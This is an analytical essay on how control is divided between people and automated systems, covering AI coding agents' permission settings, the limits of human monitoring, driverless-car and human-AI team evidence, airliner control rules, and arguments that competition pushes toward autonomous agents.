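The time spent approving an agent's actions adds up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, and found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. At 20 seconds each, approving a hundred actions would take over half an hour.

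So capability limits which levels make sense. But better models only reduce *p* and don't determine *h*, and the inequality leaves out *d*, the value the hospital had to put on having a doctor decide.

Feng and colleagues blur their own distinction between autonomy and capability when they propose a way to measure autonomy. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it passed, it would count as level 5, the observer level. If it failed, the evaluator would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The agent's level would depend on the least help it needed to pass. But a weak agent built to run unattended would fail alone and be assigned a low level, even though its design leaves the user almost nothing to do. For an agent like that, the test measures capability rather than autonomy.

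Some of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses the word for an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance. An agent that could do a whole job alone but stops to ask at every step is still highly autonomous in this sense, and autonomy increases as models improve, whatever the designer wants. Anyone who confuses this capacity with how much an agent actually does without guidance will conclude that people are bound to lose control as models improve, which doesn't follow.

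### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who debated Pattie Maes in 1997, rejects the single scale of Sheridan and Verplank's list, on which the computer can gain control only if the person loses it. He proposed putting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can score high on both.

One of his examples is the phone camera. Software sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer points, frames, zooms and picks the moment, with a preview of the picture to guide her. She has far more automation than someone with a manual camera in 1970 and, unless that person was very skilled, probably more control over how the picture turns out.

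An airbag can't combine automation with human control. It has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, before the driver has understood what is happening, so a button asking the driver to approve inflation would be useless. Shneiderman accepts this and puts airbags among the devices that have to act too fast for human control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, seem to contradict Shneiderman. They adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation into a six-step scale for agents, from no autonomy to full autonomy, and hold that an agent can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less. Both claims can be true because his concerns automation and theirs concerns autonomy. For example, the phone does much of its work automatically but takes a photograph only when somebody presses the button.

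The camera also scores high on both axes because the software sets the exposure while the photographer chooses the framing. The trade-off returns for exposure alone, since a photographer who sets it by hand takes that decision away from the software. Sheridan and Verplank's kind of scale therefore seems right for a single decision, and Shneiderman's is better for a whole task. His proposal works best as advice to automate the decisions people don't care about so that they have more control over the ones they do. To follow it, a designer has to know which decisions people care about, and photographers disagree about whether exposure is one of them.

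### One person's automation is another's augmentation

In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue against Markoff by name and consider everyone a technology affects, not just its user. They think it is misleading to sort technologies into those that automate and those that augment, because automating one worker's task can make other workers more valuable.

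Their mechanism starts with a job that requires two tasks. Output is the smaller of the two results, *Y* = min(*y*₁, *y*₂), so doing one task well produces nothing if the other is left undone. Anyone can do task 2, but only a few skilled workers can do task 1 well. Firms could split the job between two people, but some output would be lost in coordination. The economists assume this loss is large enough that firms hire only skilled workers and have them do both tasks, so everyone else has to find work elsewhere.

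In an invented example, ten workers, one of them skilled, each work two hours. Each could earn $20 an hour outside this industry, or $40 for the two hours. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces $100 of output, for which she earns between $40 and $100, depending on how well she bargains. Splitting the job reduces output by 35 per cent.

Now an AI system can do task 1, at a cost of 30 per cent of the output. Any of the ten workers can spend both hours on task 2, which doubles output to $200. The coordination loss reduces that to $130, and paying for the AI leaves $91. If firms have to compete for workers, pay can reach about $91 for everyone. That is a raise from $40 for nine of them, but a pay cut for the skilled worker if she was earning the full $100. As their engineers would see it, the developers simply replaced a human skill.

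If the example had no unskilled workers, only the pay cut would remain. The good result therefore depends on there being many people who were shut out because they lacked the scarce skill, and on firms having to compete for them. The economists acknowledge that the AI's owners may have enough market power to keep the gains, and they claim only that their story is plausible.

London's taxi drivers are their clearest example. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test of the city's streets, called the Knowledge, which takes most of them three or four years of study. Finding the way is task 1 and driving is task 2. Once phones could find the way, almost anyone with a car could do the work, and taxi drivers' wages fell. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and the economists say more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. These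 figures don't show how many hours those people drive or what they earn.

They also argue the reverse, that augmentation can hurt workers. Personal computers came out of Engelbart's tradition, and the internet did not clearly replace any particular worker. Yet both mostly helped people who were already well educated and well paid, while computers displaced many clerks and bookkeepers in the middle of the pay range.

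This is a strong objection to anyone who favours augmentation because it is good for workers in general. It is a weaker objection to a claim about who is in control, because the economists define the terms differently. They count a technology as augmentation, in what they take to be Markoff's sense, if it does things people can't do, and as automation if it does things they can. By that definition, software that suggests replies to call-centre staff is automation, since experienced staff could think of the replies themselves. But the staff can ignore the suggestions and still run the conversation. Toyota's "guardian angel" car, which Markoff offered as augmentation, would also count as automation, because an attentive driver can brake without it.

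A new Uber driver can gain income from software while losing control over the work. Navigation software has augmented the driver in the economists' sense, because it has made driving skills more valuable. But in Markoff's tradition, augmentation also means that the person directs the work, and a driver who follows the app's route to a passenger the app has assigned directs little of it.

### Who sets the level in use

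A designer may plan for one level of autonomy while users choose another. The fullest public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

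Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems reasonable, though Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who continue for 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start.

A second finding supports Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

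Users also divide control by stage, much as Parasuraman and his colleagues would have expected. In the later study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An AI model sorted the decisions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

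But users can choose only from the settings they are given. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended towards two extremes, either asking constantly for approval or giving users very little control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

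Some designers deliberately make the user's approval mandatory for one action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists run coding agents. A scientist can switch off confirmation for routine commands, but the agent must always ask before it submits a workflow.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default mode of Claude Code, a setting that most people never touch. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code would no longer ask users to approve each action in new sessions on individual and team plans. A second program, a classifier, would check each action and block those that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. This moves the default from level 5 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can switch back with a keystroke, and a company's administrator can lock the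 setting for all staff.

Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that approval had become a habit. Users approved 97 per cent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose from a careless click because they were not working on their own code, but the gap is still large. Users were far choosier about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent proposed. They seem to have controlled the decisions they cared about and approved the rest out of habit.

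Anthropic's earlier study concludes that autonomy in use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product." People at Anthropic trained the model and designed the product, so users have a real say in how much autonomy the model has, but only within limits that other people chose.

### What is left to choose

Even though autonomy comes in degrees, a company still has to choose how much to give a system, just as a council has to choose a speed limit from many possible numbers. Because there are intermediate levels, a company that has built an agent that its users only observe can't easily claim that the only alternative was to have people do everything by hand. Some small steps also matter more than others. For example, if an agent changes from acting only when the person says yes to acting unless the person says no, it will now go ahead whenever that person doesn't answer because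 they are tired, busy or asleep.

The choice between automation and augmentation makes more sense for individual tasks than for a whole job. One programmer may be happy to let an AI choose which file to edit but would resent letting it choose what to build. Another who enjoys writing code might feel the opposite, so a designer who automates the coding for both would help only the first.

Markoff's phrase also doesn't specify which people are designed in or out. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cite a study in which machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 per cent. The same software helps sellers trade abroad but takes work from translators, so a preference for augmentation can't settle whether to build it. Whoever builds it has to weigh a translator's living against many sellers' extra trade, which brings back premise 4.

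Premise 1 seems fairly secure for agents that do office work, because companies already ship different ways of dividing control between the agent and the user, sometimes within one product. It fails for the airbag, because a person can't act in time at any setting. Engineers who reject Markoff's claim suspect that many of the systems people worry about most, including cars, are more like the airbag.

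## How far engineering settles the choice

An engineer can agree that designers could divide control between people and machines in a dozen ways and still deny that they have much of a choice. If all but one of those ways regularly get people killed, as with the airbag, designers have only one acceptable option. Premise 1 is then false for that system in the only sense that matters, since a feasible design has to be good enough to use. Since about 1950, psychologists have argued that a far more common arrangement, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for mistakes, often fails too, and that improving the machine can make the problem worse.

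### The Fitts list

In 1951 ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, advised the American government on the future of air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four ways of running it. Machines could do everything, with or without people monitoring them. People could perform a few critical functions and leave the rest to semi-automatic machinery, or keep most of the critical work, with help from better displays and computers.

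To help choose, the group compared people with the machines of the day. Engineers call the result the Fitts list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven items. In shortened form:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
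| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the list assigns each function to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better, so dividing control becomes a matter of measurement. De Winter and Dodou defend the underlying idea, arguing that the list captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate a function when the machine surpasses them at it and otherwise have no reason to.

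But machines keep changing. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what people would learn to build, and their list of what people do better is now a poor guide, since computers recognise faces and learn general rules from data. Applying the rule literally would mean giving machines more of the work every decade. The rule also treats each function separately, as though taking one away from a person didn't affect how well she did the others. By 1962, Fitts himself thought the attempt to make a list was "trivial and somewhat misleading".

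His group's claims about monitoring were better supported. They knew of experiments in which people with little to do became bored and inattentive, and they pointed out that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic just beforehand. They called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They advised that "machines should monitor humans", for instance with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mainly automatic machinery guarding against collisions. The group allowed for exceptions, such as the men who monitored electrical substations.

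### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the problem gets worse as machines get better. She was mainly concerned with industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Their job becomes watching the computer and occasionally taking over when it fails.

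People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

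The rescue is also difficult because it takes time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. People who control a plant by hand have this picture, and Bainbridge reported that they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who has been watching a screen must take over without it, and with skills that may have faded from lack of use. She also usually has to take over when something unusual is happening, which makes taking over harder.

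Bainbridge's third argument, that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task", is about logic more than psychology. A company installs the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator. If it does, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, she has no standard to check against.

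These arguments are the best case that engineering settles the matter. Operators stay alert and in practice when a machine fails every day, but not when it fails every five years. Adding a human monitor to a very reliable system may therefore reassure people without making the system much safer.

Bainbridge didn't conclude that people should be removed, and she looked for ways in which computers could advise operators who stayed in control. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Where people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed that they could follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Wiener's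 premise that people are too slow to supervise machines could justify either slowing the machine down or removing the supervisor. Bainbridge's evidence counts against having a person check a fast machine, but it doesn't settle which of those two remedies to choose.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her paper and criticises designers for treating variability in human performance as a liability. On this view, many of their solutions work only because people adapt to circumstances the designers didn't foresee.

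### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

The company's account largely supports the reader's comment about Google's steering wheel under Zicari's interview. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written before Google's car project took the name Waymo, the software was good enough by the autumn of 2012 for people outside the team to try it. The volunteers, all Google employees, drove a Lexus to the freeway and merged manually, after which they could settle into a lane and let the car take over. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them.

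The people testing Google's autopilot liked it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they stopped paying attention, and one of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop. According to Arab News (*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017), John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, described footage of people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Two former engineers remembered wilder behaviour, including an employee climbing out of a window of the moving car, but a company spokesman disputed their account in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017).

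Waymo also cited research on how long drivers need to take back control. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds. In another, some took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 500 metres in that time. The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that would never need a driver.

This was a weak experiment. The company published anecdotes, with no count of how many volunteers stopped paying attention or for how long, and no comparison group. Its second reason for the decision was that it wanted to help people who cannot drive, and evidence of commuters napping could not have established that as a goal. Still, the volunteers had promised to pay attention, and their behaviour is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

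Other companies kept selling the arrangement that Google had dropped. Business Insider contrasted Waymo's approach with those of Tesla and Cadillac, whose systems drove the car while a person supervised. Just Auto reported that, after a Tesla crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board determined that the car's design had allowed its driver to rely too much on the automation. So there is good evidence that the arrangement is dangerous, but not enough to have stopped companies from selling it.

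Google tested only one form of assistance, in which the car drives and the person is the backup. Fitts and his colleagues had recommended the opposite, in which the person does the work and the machine monitors, and Toyota's "guardian angel" is almost exactly this. Steering keeps the driver engaged in driving. Google's experience is therefore a reason to avoid using the person as a backup, but designers can still choose either full autonomy or a system that monitors a human driver.

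### Driverless cars against assisted drivers

Choosing between the two ends requires evidence on how safe each is. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest peer-reviewed figures for Waymo's driverless taxis, covering 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. It compares them with human crash rates drawn from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the kinds of vehicle, kinds of road and places in which Waymo operated. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles in which anyone reported an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

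Waymo supplied the mileage and counts the analysis among its own. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a separate comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a fair comparison is hard because people don't report about half of all crashes to the police, whereas the companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities.

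The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this is very weak evidence because one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly. Collision Repair Mag gives the Austin mileage as about 555,000, over which human drivers crashing at the four-city rate would have had two or three crashes.

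The comparison has further limits. It left out freeways, because Waymo didn't use them in those years, and freeways are where Google had tested its commuters. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, limits its results to the driverless vehicles studied, so they don't show that any other company's cars are safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in the car to be hurt. Deaths are also too rare to compare over 50 million miles, since American drivers have little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

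Markoff's question also calls for comparing a driverless car with a driver who has good assistance, rather than with an average driver in an average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that comes closest to this comparison. Across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

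Those four figures also allow a rough estimate of how much assistance helps. Waymo's property claims run at 12 per cent of the average rate and 14 per cent of the rate for newer cars, so the newer cars' rate is 12/14, or about 86 per cent, of the average. For injury claims, the result is 8/10, or 80 per cent. So people in newer, assisted cars had perhaps 14 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, a much smaller gain than Waymo's. Owners of new cars may differ from other drivers, and carmakers could build better assistance systems than those sold so far. But there is strong evidence that autonomy is safer on the city streets where Waymo runs, and anyone who wants to keep a driver at the wheel there has to justify the extra crashes.

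### When a person makes the machine worse

Driving could be unusual, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a broader test. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results are spread) below the better party. This is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64 on the same measure. An engineer could conclude that AI improves people's performance but that adding people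 to AI tends to make the results worse.

The average hides a split, though. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One team's experiments show both results, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Share of correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
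|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, which is demanding. Suppose that a person judges 55 per cent of the reviews correctly, the AI judges 73 per cent correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. Both are right 40 per cent of the time. Exactly one is right 48 per cent of the time, and because a review is either fake or genuine, these are the cases where they disagree. The AI is right in 69 per cent of them. A person who always deferred to the AI would score 73 per cent, and to do better she would have to settle more than 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly. A team score of 69 per cent implies that people settled only about 60 per cent correctly. They were right to overrule the AI sometimes,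 but they did so more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Neither having the AI explain itself nor having it state its confidence made a significant difference across the experiments, but the type of task did. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to show a gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons, and the gain could be due to chance.

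There are reasons not to generalise from −0.23. Results varied enormously between experiments. The benchmark was also hard to beat, because the researchers chose whichever of the human or the AI did better after seeing the scores, which a designer cannot do in advance. And in over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand so that each side did the part it was better at. They showed a small average gain, again too uncertain to rely on. The evidence is mostly against one way of combining people with AI, in which a person reviews the complete answer of a machine that is better at the task than she is.

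More recent medical trials are consistent with this. In a study published in 2026, Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The participants were members of the public, so the trial isn't evidence about doctors.

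In Sweden, the MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first graded each mammogram for risk. Most then went to one radiologist, and only the riskiest went to two, who could also see what the AI had marked. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do in the AI-supported group. This design is closer to the planned division of work that few of the earlier experiments had tried. But no woman in the trial had her mammogram read by the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done by itself. The pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found seems to hold where researchers have tested it, but some of the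 most important trials weren't designed to test it.

If it does hold, more tasks that now resemble the bird task will come to resemble the review task as AI improves. A designer who keeps a person in charge for the sake of accuracy is relying, as Licklider did, on a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

### Two rules for the same emergency

Airliners are the best-known case of engineers looking at similar facts and building different things. In a modern jet, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The designers therefore have to decide what happens when a pilot attempts a manoeuvre that the computers are programmed to treat as dangerous. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the computers prevent it in normal operation. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest climb the aircraft can manage without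 stalling. On the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it.

American and European regulators certified both aircraft. They evidently thought either rule could meet their safety standards, so engineering left more than one acceptable answer to the question of who has final authority.

Defenders of each rule cite a flight in its favour. In 2009 an A320 lost both engines over New York, and its captain could hold the nose up all the way down to the Hudson River without risk of stalling, because the computers prevented it. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out with a force well beyond what its designers had allowed for. The aircraft was badly damaged, but it landed. It was an older type with no computer to limit the pilots' commands, and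 defenders of Boeing's rule ask what would have happened if it had had one.

Accident rates would be better evidence than stories, but fatal accidents are too rare for a reliable comparison. Suppose two equally safe types of airliner have each flown the same number of flights and have had six fatal accidents between them. Chance alone would split those accidents four to two or more unevenly about 69 per cent of the time, so a type with twice as many crashes as its rival might be no more dangerous. Different airlines also fly the two makers' aircraft on different routes, with different training and maintenance. An analyst would have to remove the effects of these differences before attributing any gap in safety to the rule about final authority.

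The worst accidents don't fit the rules neatly either. In 2009 an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disengaged, and the computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which allowed the pilots to stall the aircraft. Boeing is known for trusting pilots, but in 2018 and 2019 two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed when pilots could not overcome software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The two crashes killed 346 people.

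The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under either rule, and it would probably have revealed a large difference between them. It can't show that they are equally safe, or which is better. Until it can, choosing between them means deciding whether to guard more against a pilot who breaks a sound aircraft or a computer that stops a pilot who is right. More data might one day settle this, since both mistakes risk the same people's lives. The example is also narrow, because both companies keep two pilots in the cockpit and automate most of the flight, and their rules differ only for a few seconds that most pilots never experience.

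### Better by what measure?

In his foreword to the 1951 report, the psychologist Morris Viteles wrote that finding adequate criteria was in many ways central to this kind of research. Fitts and colleagues wanted air traffic control to be safe and efficient, and they recommended interesting work for controllers because bored people are inefficient. A controller might want interesting work for its own sake. Both could learn from the same experiment how bored people become, but only the controller would consider boredom a problem even when no aircraft was late.

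The more recent findings also depend on the choice of measure. Vaccaro and colleagues say that using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have been preferable if one considers only the kinds of performance the researchers studied. For fake reviews, the measure was accuracy. It gives equal weight to deleting an honest review and keeping a false one, much as it did to missed diseases and false alarms. Bainbridge noted that people would stay involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Better control software would not remove that reason, because it concerns what people want.

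Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site that covers street safety, accepted the IIHS result but objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. Counting crashes more accurately can't resolve this objection, which is about what the cars should be compared with.

Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. An airbag that waited for approval would be worse for everyone, whatever they valued, so the only defensible design is one that acts automatically. Engineering also nearly rules out a car that drives itself until it needs a distracted person to take over within seconds, although buyers clearly value its convenience, but several other designs remain. At least two designs are defensible for airliners, and the same is true for breast screening, at least until somebody tests the AI on its own. For detecting fake reviews, only one is defensible if accuracy is all that matters, which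 may be about right for a website with millions of reviews.

Cars on city streets are the hardest case because autonomous cars are much safer there, but some people value driving themselves. On the IIHS figures, human drivers have 2.78 more reportable crashes per million miles than Waymo, or one more every 360,000 miles. At those rates, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have, on average, one extra crash every 36 years by driving herself. A person who loves driving could understand these facts correctly and still think it worth the risk. But she also puts other people at risk, such as cyclists, and they might weigh it differently.

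## Whether competition leaves a choice to make

Premise 2 of the argument is that cost and competition leave more than one design open. The objection is that customers buy whichever design gives them the most for their money, so a company that prefers a different design loses them to a rival. Someone who makes this objection can still accept that engineers have found two workable rules for an airliner's controls.

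Applied to history in general, this claim becomes technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices cannot much alter. The fullest recent defence of that view is Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *The future of AI is already written* (2025), which takes up Markoff's question of whether to create agents that automate entire jobs or tools that merely assist people. They call this "a false choice" because, they argue, somebody will build the agents either way. The three founded Mechanize, which sells automation and aims to automate the whole economy.

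### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and that once those exist, somebody soon finds the next. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues apply this pattern to AI by estimating that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

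They next point to societies that developed similar technologies and institutions without any contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a monarch and tax collectors in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then argue that people cannot give up a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. America could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years. They admit that human cloning looks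 like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

Finally, they argue that full automation is a technology of this kind, using room cleaning as an example. A company could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or it could build a robot that cleans the room alone. Every room still needs a person if cleaners get better tools, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

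The example is right about volume. Suppose a cleaner does 10 rooms a day and better tools raise that to 20. A hotel chain with 10,000 rooms then needs 500 cleaners, and has to hire more to grow. But the chain will compare costs first. If a cleaner costs $160 a day, each room costs $8 in wages, so a robot that does 10 rooms a day has to cost less than $80 a day, including repairs. Robots may well become that cheap, since their prices tend to fall and wages don't. Even if robots do all the cleaning, the chain could still choose between employing nobody and employing 20 people who each supervise 50 robots and decide which rooms to leave alone.

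Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is desirable, because it could bring medical cures and great wealth, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest gives readers a reason to check their evidence but doesn't refute it. Luke Drago, their most thorough critic, also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that learns one person's values and knowledge and works only for that person.

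### Tools and agents

An older dispute better explains why competition might favour autonomy. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a safer way to build very capable systems. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Tool AI* gives his example of Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the user but doesn't drive there. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would best serve some goal. The tool then presents the result in a form people can use, whereas the agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, he thought they could usually choose to build the tool.

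The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's high-speed share trading, better software can at most double the trading speed. In general, if a person takes up a share *s* of the time, better software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*s*.

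This bottleneck gets worse as machines improve. Suppose an hour-long job consists of 54 minutes of computing and 6 minutes in which a person checks the result. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If the computer becomes ten times faster, the computing takes 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes 11.4. The 6-minute check is now over half the job, so a rival who skips it finishes in less than half the time.

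Gwern makes a similar point about quality with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters picked most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, they were increasingly losing because of their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Vaccaro and her colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, where adding a person helped only when the person was better than the AI.

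He also has what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can do everything a tool does by reporting its answer and taking no action, so it does better where acting helps and equally well where it doesn't. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. Without that experience, it may act when it shouldn't and do worse than a system that cannot act.

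Much of Gwern's evidence for this second argument concerns choices inside the program, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to learn from. These choices improve results but have little bearing on how control is divided between people and AI. A screening program can select where to look on a mammogram and still leave every decision about the patient to a radiologist. The economic argument is the one that threatens premise 2, but Gwern claims only that there is economic pressure to adopt agents. He allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop their adoption.

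*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the spread of agents to companies meeting user demand. It adds the engineering claim that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, Karnofsky's two steps may be harder to separate than he thought.

### What would have to be inevitable

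People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will exist someday, that its date and design are already fixed, or that everyone will have to use it in a certain way. Barnett and colleagues have good evidence for the first claim about many technologies, but much less for the other two.

Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is essential. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But both men worked from the same published chemistry, in countries that had trained chemists and buyers for the metal, so their case doesn't show what would have happened without demand for aluminium in either country. The estimate about GPT-4 has a similar limit, because it depends on somebody making the decision to spend the money.

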